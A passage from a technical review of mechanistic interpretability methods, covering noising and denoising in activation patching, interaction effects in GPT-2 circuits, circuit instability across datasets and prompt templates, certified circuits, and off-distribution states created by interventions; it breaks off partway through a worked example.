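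On the IOI task, patching identified different heads after noise than after token replacement. With noise, L0H10 appeared to harm performance, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name. This may be because the two corruptions affect the name movers' attention differently. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After token replacement they kept this pattern with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference after token replacement but only 49% after noise.

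So the noise had damaged more than the information about the names. Zhang and Nanda suspected that it put the network into states that ordinary text doesn't produce, though they called their evidence tentative. They recommended token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers no longer used noise much.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, which researchers call denoising, puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising instead puts a corrupted activation into the clean run.

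    noising effect   = m(clean) − m(clean run with the unit's corrupted activation)
    denoising effect = m(corrupted run with the unit's clean activation) − m(corrupted)

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising test different things. Noising tests whether the unit's clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour when everything else is clean, while denoising tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else is corrupted.

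An example with two units, A and B, is enough to separate the questions. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and we patch only A.

| Output | Clean run | A noised | A denoised | Corrupted run | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the output is A OR B, noising A changes nothing because B is still 1, while denoising A alone restores the output. If the output is A AND B, noising A removes the output, while denoising A changes nothing because B is still 0. The same holds for B, so someone who only used noising would conclude that neither input to an OR mattered. In real transformers, redundant heads behave roughly like an OR, and heads that depend on one another in sequence behave roughly like an AND.

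Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to classify the connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections of the same kind into the same component. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. On the IOI task, OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions.

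These labels depend on keeping about the same number of connections in both searches, since otherwise additive connections end up in the wrong class. Using both searches made the circuits more complete, in that removing them did more damage, but not noticeably better at reproducing the model's behaviour. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same combined search.

"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects what the head copied, although the network couldn't have produced that activation without the head.

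A successful patch doesn't show that a mechanism is unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other sets of units may be equally sufficient, and that a claim of necessity has to specify what stays fixed when the unit is removed. It recommends testing in both directions, which seems the minimum before calling a set of units "the" mechanism.

### A formula for the difference

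*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, to derive an exact expression for the gap between the two effects. Y(r, u) is the metric when the rest of the network has its state from input r and the unit has its activation from input u. The clean input is c, and the corrupted input is k.

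    Y(c, c)   clean run               Y(c, k)   noised run
    Y(k, c)   denoised run            Y(k, k)   corrupted run

    noising effect     N = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)
    denoising effect   P = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

Subtracting P from N gives the interaction I:

    I = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k)
    N = P + I

"The rest of the network" means whatever reaches the later layers by routes that bypass the unit. A transformer always has such routes because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past each component. The later layers recompute in every run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call P the pure indirect effect because it measures the unit's influence while everything that bypasses the unit keeps its corrupted value. I is how much that influence changes when everything that bypasses the unit takes its clean value instead.

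The formula gives the right answers for the two-unit cases:

    A OR B:    I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1,   so N = 1 − 1 = 0
    A AND B:   I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1,   so N = 0 + 1 = 1
    A + B:     I = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 =  0,   so N = 1 + 0 = 1

The total change in the metric splits up similarly. If D = Y(c, k) − Y(k, k) is the effect of switching only the bypass, then Y(c, c) − Y(k, k) = P + D + I. The interaction I comes from the unit and the bypass together, but noising counts all of it as the unit's effect.

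Names and signs vary between authors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call N the natural indirect effect, but Judea Pearl introduced that term, and his definition corresponds to P. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a "cross-interaction" for two units, which is the effect of noising both minus the sum of the effects of noising each separately. In A OR B, noising either unit alone does nothing and noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1, although I is −1 for each unit.

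### When the two effects agree

Let z be the residual stream in the corrupted run, at the point where the unit writes to it. Switching from the corrupted to the clean input changes the unit's output by d_u and everything else in the stream by d_r. The four runs have the states z, z + d_u, z + d_r and z + d_u + d_r, which form the corners of a parallelogram. Let F map this state to the metric through the later layers.

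The interaction is zero if the unit or its bypass doesn't change between the two inputs. It is also zero if F is additive over these states, meaning that adding d_u has the same effect with or without d_r. A linear F meets this condition however far apart the states are. In general, if F is smooth,

    |I| ≤ ‖d_u‖ · ‖d_r‖ · max ‖∇²F‖

where ∇²F is the matrix of second derivatives and the maximum runs over the parallelogram. Second derivatives appear because N and P both measure the change in F along d_u, one with d_r present and the other without it. Their difference therefore depends on how the slope along d_u changes as one moves along d_r. Suppose F multiplies the unit's value by the bypass's value, and both go from 1 to 3. The clean, noised, denoised and corrupted outputs are 9, 3, 3 and 1, so N is 6, P is 2 and I is 4. The bound is also 4, since both changes have length 2 and the second-derivative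 matrix has norm 1.

To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and computed the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical orderings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted sentence changes one word between singular and plural, and 0.919 for IOI with the names swapped. It fell to 0.603 for a gender bias task and 0.509 for IOI with three unrelated names. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the corrupted sentence gives a starting year ending in 01. Larger models had lower correlations on Greater-Than and on IOI with unrelated names. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of 0.15 on that version of IOI, and GPT-2 XL had 0.10 on Greater-Than.

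Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. Their explanation agrees with the bound, which depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is. But similar wording is only a rough guide, because the Greater-Than prompts differ in just two digits.

They found much less interaction in 129 small transformers compiled with Tracr, like the one that Miller and colleagues examined. In 99 of these, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects usually just add up. Good results on compiled programs are therefore weak evidence that a circuit-finding method copes with interaction.

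### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

These scores can be compared with the roles that Wang and colleagues independently established for the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 sentence pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. The effects below are in logits, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
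|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |

Because of a negative interaction, most of L9H9's effect does not show up under noising, and L9H6 looks harmful even though it copies the right name. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. These four rank between 4 and 12 under denoising but between 15 and 128 under noising, so a researcher who kept only the top heads by noising would probably discard some of them.

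Noising places all nine of the circuit's duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising places only L5H5 there. The corrupted sentence contains no repeated name, so restoring one of the heads that help detect repetition gives the rest of the network little useful information. When the corruption swaps the names instead, the interaction nearly disappears, and even noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

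A negative interaction can show that a head has a backup or is one, as in the OR case, but it doesn't always. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising the three name movers together and measuring the backups again. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had about the same effect as before. The effect of L10H2, whose own interaction was only −0.07, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 changed from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The eight backups Gong and colleagues studied did contribute more in total when the name movers were gone, but the total can increase even if individual heads respond very unevenly.

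A head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which other heads are responsible. L10H7 may contribute to the name movers' negative interaction, because it is a negative name mover whose harmful effect disappears when the name movers are noised.

### Disagreement without any interaction

Patching and ablation can also disagree in a network where every effect simply adds up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studied ablations that delete one or a few directions from a component's weights. For a single component, this has the same result as zeroing the corresponding part of its activation and letting the rest recompute. In Khemais's idealised model, each unit adds its activation, times a fixed weight, to a score, and the sign of the score determines the decision. If a unit has activation a on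 one input and b on another, and weight w, then

    patching it from the first input into the second changes the score by   w(a − b)
    ablating it on the second input changes the score by                    −wb

The effect of patching a unit depends on how its value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its value on one of them. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

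Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one unit flips the decision but ablating any one unit doesn't. With two units, it reduces to s = u₁ + u₂, where the sign of s gives the decision. On input A both units are 1, so s = 2. On input B both are −½, so s = −1. Patching either unit from A into B gives s = 1 − ½ = ½, which flips the decision. Ablating either unit on B by setting it to 0 gives s = 0 − ½ = −½, which doesn't. Each unit would therefore seem decisive from patching alone but dispensable from ablation alone, even though no self-repair is involved.

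In this example, the conclusion also depends on the metric. The score is a sum, so the interaction is zero, and noising or denoising one unit changes the score by 3/2. But if the researcher treats A as the clean input and records only the decision, the same two units look like an OR. Denoising one unit flips the decision, while noising one lowers the score from 2 to ½, which does not change the decision. This supports Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use a continuous metric such as the logit difference when exploring, because a threshold can make units look redundant.

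A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), compared patching units with zeroing them in a trained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each of five pairs of IOI sentences, a search chose six heads or feed-forward blocks that restored the clean behaviour when patched together, and Khemais then zeroed the same six. The effects of patching and zeroing differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is the full effect. For the pair with the names Anna and Mike, patching the six units recovered the entire logit difference, but zeroing them left 76% of the difference between the two sentences in place.

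This is a clear case of units that are sufficient but not necessary. It is weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of contrast and level, because the experiment covered only one task and five sentence pairs, and a trained network also has interactions and self-repair. For three of the pairs, Khemais could measure the interaction between a head and a feed-forward block, which was 7% to 33% of the sum of their separate effects.

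### Is the interaction an error?

If noising mixes a unit's own effect with an interaction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding about the mechanism. They argue that removing it and ranking units by denoising alone only changes which heads the ranking misses, as L5H5 and L8H6 show. Epidemiologists already report interactions as findings. In one study that Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite, drinking alcohol was associated with more infections by the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and fewer in older people. This difference was the main result, and a single average effect of alcohol would have concealed it.

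Interactions between groups of heads support this view. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75 when the other 118 heads were intact. Noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Whether the 118 heads outside the circuit help the model therefore depends on the state of the circuit. They raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised.

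Changing several blocks together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the Greater-Than task, ablating one early feed-forward block had an effect of 0.374 and ablating the next had an effect of 0.517, but ablating both had an effect of 1.107, which suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Zhang and Nanda had found something similar in GPT-2 XL, where patching five adjacent blocks together produced a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of the single-block effects.

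The case for treating interactions as information is convincing, but they are hard to interpret without prior knowledge. Duplicate token heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions with the rest of the network. Noising an S-inhibition head makes a duplicate token head matter less, because the signal about the repetition no longer gets through. It also reduces the harm that a negative name mover does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could tell these cases apart because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that interactions will be harder to read where functions are spread across many components.

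Measuring every combination of heads isn't feasible either. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets. Gong and colleagues kept their search for backup heads manageable by testing each candidate against only one set, the main heads.

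## How the answer depends on the inputs used

The effects in the last two sections were measured on inputs that a researcher had chosen, such as the IOI sentences. On other inputs, the same unit can get a different description or importance score. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study that did not use perturbation. They wanted to know what single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer for language, respond to, so they gave BERT a large set of sentences and read the ten that activated a neuron most strongly.

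What neuron 221 appeared to respond to depended on the dataset. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of a song. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a sample of sentences from novels, they described somebody taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear answer and no reason to doubt it.

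Many other neurons behaved the same way. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples for neurons, but only 4 of 29 random sets. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets of top examples for random directions, so a clear pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

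### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation is the point's position along one axis. Sentences about similar things lie close together, and each dataset mostly occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences along an axis therefore come from a different part of the space in each dataset, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar whatever the axis represents.

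Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts by how they are arranged in this space. A global concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts. A dataset-level concept does so only inside the region one dataset occupies. A local concept forms a cluster, with no direction along which it becomes steadily more common. If the top sentences for an axis all come from one such cluster, a reader can mistake the cluster's topic for the meaning of the axis.

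To look for directions that hold more widely, they sorted each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, depending on the dataset, but only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, because five random groups fall into order 1.7% of the time in one dataset but only about once in 13 million times in four independent ones. So BERT has some global directions, although most relationships that held in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

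Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that researchers should test an explanation on several datasets, but they believe the illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at strongly activating sentences. Their example is a neuron that activates for pets. Suppose the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates for the dogs and the cat, which fit both "pet" and "animal". To reject "animal", one has to check images that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. A score that does this divides the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either. "Pet" then scores 1 and "animal" scores 3/6.

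For neuron 221, the corresponding check is whether it stays inactive on other questions about songs. Oikarinen and colleagues did not rerun the BERT experiment, so it is unknown how much of the illusion this check would remove. It could not remove all of it, because a score computed on Quora questions cannot measure how a neuron responds to Wikipedia sentences that begin with a date. The neuron computed the same function on every dataset, since BERT's weights did not change.

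### Importance as an average

A unit's measured effect depends on the inputs too, because it is an average over a distribution D. If a second input x′ supplies the replacement activation, the average runs over pairs of inputs, where m is again the metric:

    e(u, x, x′) = m(x, do(u = u(x′))) − m(x)
    E(u, D)     = average of e(u, x, x′) over pairs (x, x′) drawn from D

E is the importance that papers usually report. For a given network and metric, it depends on both the unit u and the distribution D. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) use this definition in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and treat the effect on a single pair as a random variable. That effect varies partly because the rest of the network is in a different state on each input, which produces the interaction effect.

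Suppose ablating unit A lowers the logit difference by 5 on sentences that contain a date and doesn't change it on other sentences, while ablating unit B lowers it by 0.1 on every sentence. The table shows the average drop for each unit.

| Share of sentences with a date | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.1 |

If 1% of sentences contain a date, B ranks above A, although A matters greatly for dates and B matters little for anything. The ranking reverses once dates appear in more than 2% of sentences. The rows differ only in their mixture of sentences, and each unit's effect on a given sentence stays the same.

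Small samples make this worse. If dates appear in 1% of sentences, a random sample of 100 contains no date 37% of the time, and A's measured effect is zero. Taking the median instead of the mean doesn't help, because A's median effect is zero whenever fewer than half the sentences contain a date. Averaging separately over sentences with and without dates would reveal A's role, but a researcher has to suspect that dates matter before splitting the sentences this way.

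### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each input in the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. For a single connection, averaging over 100 independent inputs would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, so this much variation isn't a serious problem.

Estimating effects and selecting the largest ones also make the results less stable. Exact measurement requires separate runs for every connection and input, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates an effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the slope of the metric. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Researchers then rank the connections and keep the top ones, so a small error can change whether a connection near the cut-off is included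 in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. They extracted circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

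| What changed between extractions | Overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The first row describes bootstrap resampling, a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than new wording did, possibly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original dataset. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. The table is therefore poor evidence that wording matters less than sampling, but better evidence that one extraction from one dataset is unreliable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if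 its average overlap under bootstrap resampling is at least 0.8.

Changing the algorithm's settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. On the IOI task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one setting gave a circuit of nine connections, only one of which was also in the median circuit, which had six. That is an overlap of 0.07, though in circuits this small a single connection changes the overlap considerably. All the IOI circuits in that comparison also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so they are weak evidence of how the model does the task.

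In another test, Méloux and colleagues produced the corrupted inputs x′ by adding noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small. The circuits changed as the noise increased, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. These changes need not be errors, because the noise is part of the definition of x′ and each amplitude is therefore a different perturbation, to which the model may respond differently.

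These experiments don't show how much of the instability would disappear with better measurements. Some of it may come from limited samples and approximations, which researchers could improve, and some from non-identifiability, meaning that several circuits would fit the evidence equally well even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that their overlap score counts all connections equally, so it could miss a core of connections that stays stable while the others change.

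### Better estimates and prompt templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variance to the approximation. EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, moves the input gradually from the corrupted version to the clean one, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies this average by the total change in the activation. This can give the wrong answer if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose a unit adds a² to the metric, and its activation a stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1. Its true effect is 1, but the slope, 2a, averages 0 over the first half and 1 over the second, so EAP-IG gives 0.5. A second unit whose activation also goes from 0 to 1, but which adds 0.8a, gets the correct score of 0.8 and wrongly ranks above the first.

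Wu and colleagues instead multiply the slope at each step by the change in the activation during that step, and add up the products. This gives 1 for the first unit and 0.8 for the second. They prove that their method, CEAP, always ranks units correctly when the effects add up, as they do here, and that EAP-IG does not always do so. When they drew several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, the circuits CEAP found in different samples generally overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found.

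Better estimates did not remove the dependence on wording. Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, fixed sentence patterns with slots for the words that vary. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit extracted from a mixture of templates therefore depends on the proportion of each template, just as the ranking of units A and B depended on the share of dates.

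They found that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, they argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. They also tested models trained to keep most of their weights at zero, hoping these would use the same circuit for every template. In these sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, which suggests the overlap may just result from having fewer components available.

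A faithfulness score is relative to the full model, so if the full model's output barely changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt, even a small discrepancy produces a very large score. On one prompt, the error reached about 80, where 0 is perfect. This effect may explain some of the variation between prompts that Miller and colleagues found when they scored the IOI circuit.

### Circuits certified against changes in the dataset

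If circuits change because some components barely qualify, one remedy is to leave those components out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any circuit-finding algorithm:

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p, and run the algorithm on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000) and count how often the algorithm selects each component.
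3. Include a component if it was selected in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it was left out in more than a share τ, and otherwise abstain. The final circuit contains only the included components.

They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these decisions withstand up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and r is the largest whole number for which

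    pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

When two datasets differ by r edits, the random deletions remove all the edited examples with probability pʳ, and the algorithm then runs on the same data in both cases. A component's share of the votes can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above τ, it is still above τ − (1 − pʳ), which is at least one half when the condition holds. The component therefore keeps its majority, though a fresh run on the edited dataset could still abstain if the share fell below τ.

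For image networks, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives a radius of r = 1. They reached radii of up to 59 with larger datasets. At the same τ, a radius of 59 requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run. That guarantee would still not cover a switch to a new template, because the switch replaces every prompt.

On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In an image classifier, the neurons left out of the certified circuit for "digital watch" tended to activate for hands and wrists, which often appear in pictures of watches. When the researchers extracted circuits again from images of a different style, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary ones did.

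The accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%, so a high score may partly reflect a bias towards the circuit's own class. Judging a neuron only by its top examples has a similar problem, because neither test includes inputs that could count against the explanation.

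### When different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits that share no components may or may not reflect different mechanisms, as two small networks illustrate. Each network takes a positive number s as input and has units u and v.

    Network 1:   u = s,   v = s         y = max(u, v)
    Network 2:   u = s,   v = 10 − s    y = u under cue A,  y = v under cue B

In network 1, an algorithm that searches for the smallest sufficient circuit could select u on one dataset and v on another, because either is enough. In network 2, it would select u on a dataset with cue A and v on a dataset with cue B. In both cases, the two selected circuits have zero overlap. Keeping only u and testing the network on the second dataset distinguishes the cases. Network 1 still gives the right answer, which shows that only the description of its mechanism changed with the inputs, whereas network 2 fails because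 the mechanism itself changed.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied such transfer tests to the 75 circuits they extracted from five Pythia models. In their copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and must then predict the target. The rule is the same whichever words appear. The researchers drew the words from four bands by how often they occur in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per model for each of the five conditions.

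The circuits varied with word frequency. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlaps were 0.385 and 0.366. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. Someone who compared only the circuits' structure could have concluded that the models have special machinery for rare words.

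The functional tests gave little support to that conclusion. The researchers added the connections found in only one condition to those common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. If the added connections had been specialised, the second figure should have been much smaller. In a separate test that did not use the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

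About 90% of the connections specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three extractions for that condition. This fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' proposal that several connections can serve the same function and small differences in the data determine which ones the algorithm keeps. The shared core that recovers nearly all of the circuits' accuracy consists of connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the largest model, a smaller core limited to connections found in all five recovered only 14% of that accuracy.

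The circuits transferred imperfectly between rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The models also reached their final prediction in later layers when the words were rare. These results are evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but not against all differences in how the models process them.

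### Could the tests have found a difference?

Failing to find specialised mechanisms means little if the tests could not have detected them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case like network 2 by training ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other meant it should answer from a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the later feed-forward blocks did the reverse.

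The researchers ran their usual analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the mechanisms rely on largely different components in a small model. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a large pretrained model.

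They also note that the study covers one family of models and varies only word frequency. The smallest advantage the transfer test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test would also miss specialisation inside a component, and it could miss cases where two bands use the same connection at different positions in the text, because the algorithm keeps or removes a connection at all positions together. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over between bands, although one of the five models showed a 1.9-point advantage on the band its circuits came from.

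Given these results, the low overlap between the circuits for Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates doesn't by itself establish that GPT-2 small uses two mechanisms for subject–verb agreement. Still, overlap close to zero is more suggestive than the modest differences between frequency bands, and it seems closer to the result for the two rules in the small transformers. Running the circuits from one group of templates on prompts from the other would be a more direct test. Wu and colleagues report one failure of transfer, in which patching a circuit chosen to promote plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another. This one case doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is evidence about what the circuits do, which their overlap can't provide.

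## Internal states that no ordinary input produces

Even when the input is ordinary, changing one of a network's units may put the network in an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state that no ordinary input produces. Activation patching, for instance, mixes activations from two sentences, and perhaps no single sentence would produce that mixture. Zero ablation and Gaussian noise can also create such states. If the network gives the expected answer in an off-distribution state, it may have reached that answer by a mechanism it never normally uses.

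Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use a circle to show how easily patching can produce a state that no ordinary input produces. Suppose two neurons' activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. One input gives c + (r, 0) and another gives c + (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron's activation from the first input into the second gives c + (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, although each activation is normal by itself.

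They also prove, more generally, that patching single neurons is certain to stay within the natural states (those that ordinary inputs produce) only if every combination of the neurons' naturally occurring activations is also a natural state. If the set of natural states is convex, it must then be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If one neuron is high only when another is high too, the set isn't a box and some patches will leave it. The proof doesn't establish how many patches will leave the set or how far outside it they will go.

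Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move the internal states of language models with seven or eight billion parameters from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between a model's average activations under two conditions. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search, described below, swaps learned directions between inputs. The researchers used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set would have to move to match another set. All three methods produced states further from the natural ones than a second set of natural states was. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

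Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a vector to the residual stream almost surely creates a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so their states are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted state almost surely misses them all. Even a vector chosen to reproduce another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to match that prompt's state at the next. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and randomly drawn initial weights. However, a shift too small to affect the output would normally miss every prompt's state too, so the theorem doesn't show that the mismatch has a meaningful effect on later layers.

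### Departures that the later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if the computation that follows ignores it. The simplest case is a change v that the next weight matrix W turns into zero, so that W(h + v) = Wh. If W adds two activations, for example, the states (2, 3) and (4, 1) both give 5, and moving from one to the other has no effect downstream. If ψ stands for all the later computation and X for a set of natural states, the changes that never matter are

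    N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }

A perturbation can create an internal state that no ordinary input produces and still leave the output unchanged on a particular input. Suppose unit u has an activation of 1 when unit v is low and 4 when v is high, and the later layers use only the sign of u. Patching the 1 into an input where v is high creates a pair of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because u is still positive.

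### A unit that no natural input switches on

Other departures are misleading, or "pernicious" in Grant and colleagues' term. They may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural states but affects the output under an intervention. In the researchers' example, four activations h feed into three ReLU units, and the network adds up the results:

    s = sum of the entries of ReLU(W·h + b)

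          0.75   0.25    0     0.5            −0.5
    W =   0      1       0     0        b =   −0.5
          1      1      −1    −1               0

The decision is class A if s is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, and the mean difference between the classes is

    mean of A − mean of B = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5)
                          = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = δ

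A researcher who thinks δ represents the difference between A and B would add it to the class-B states and see whether the decision changes.

| State | h | Three ReLU units | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | A |
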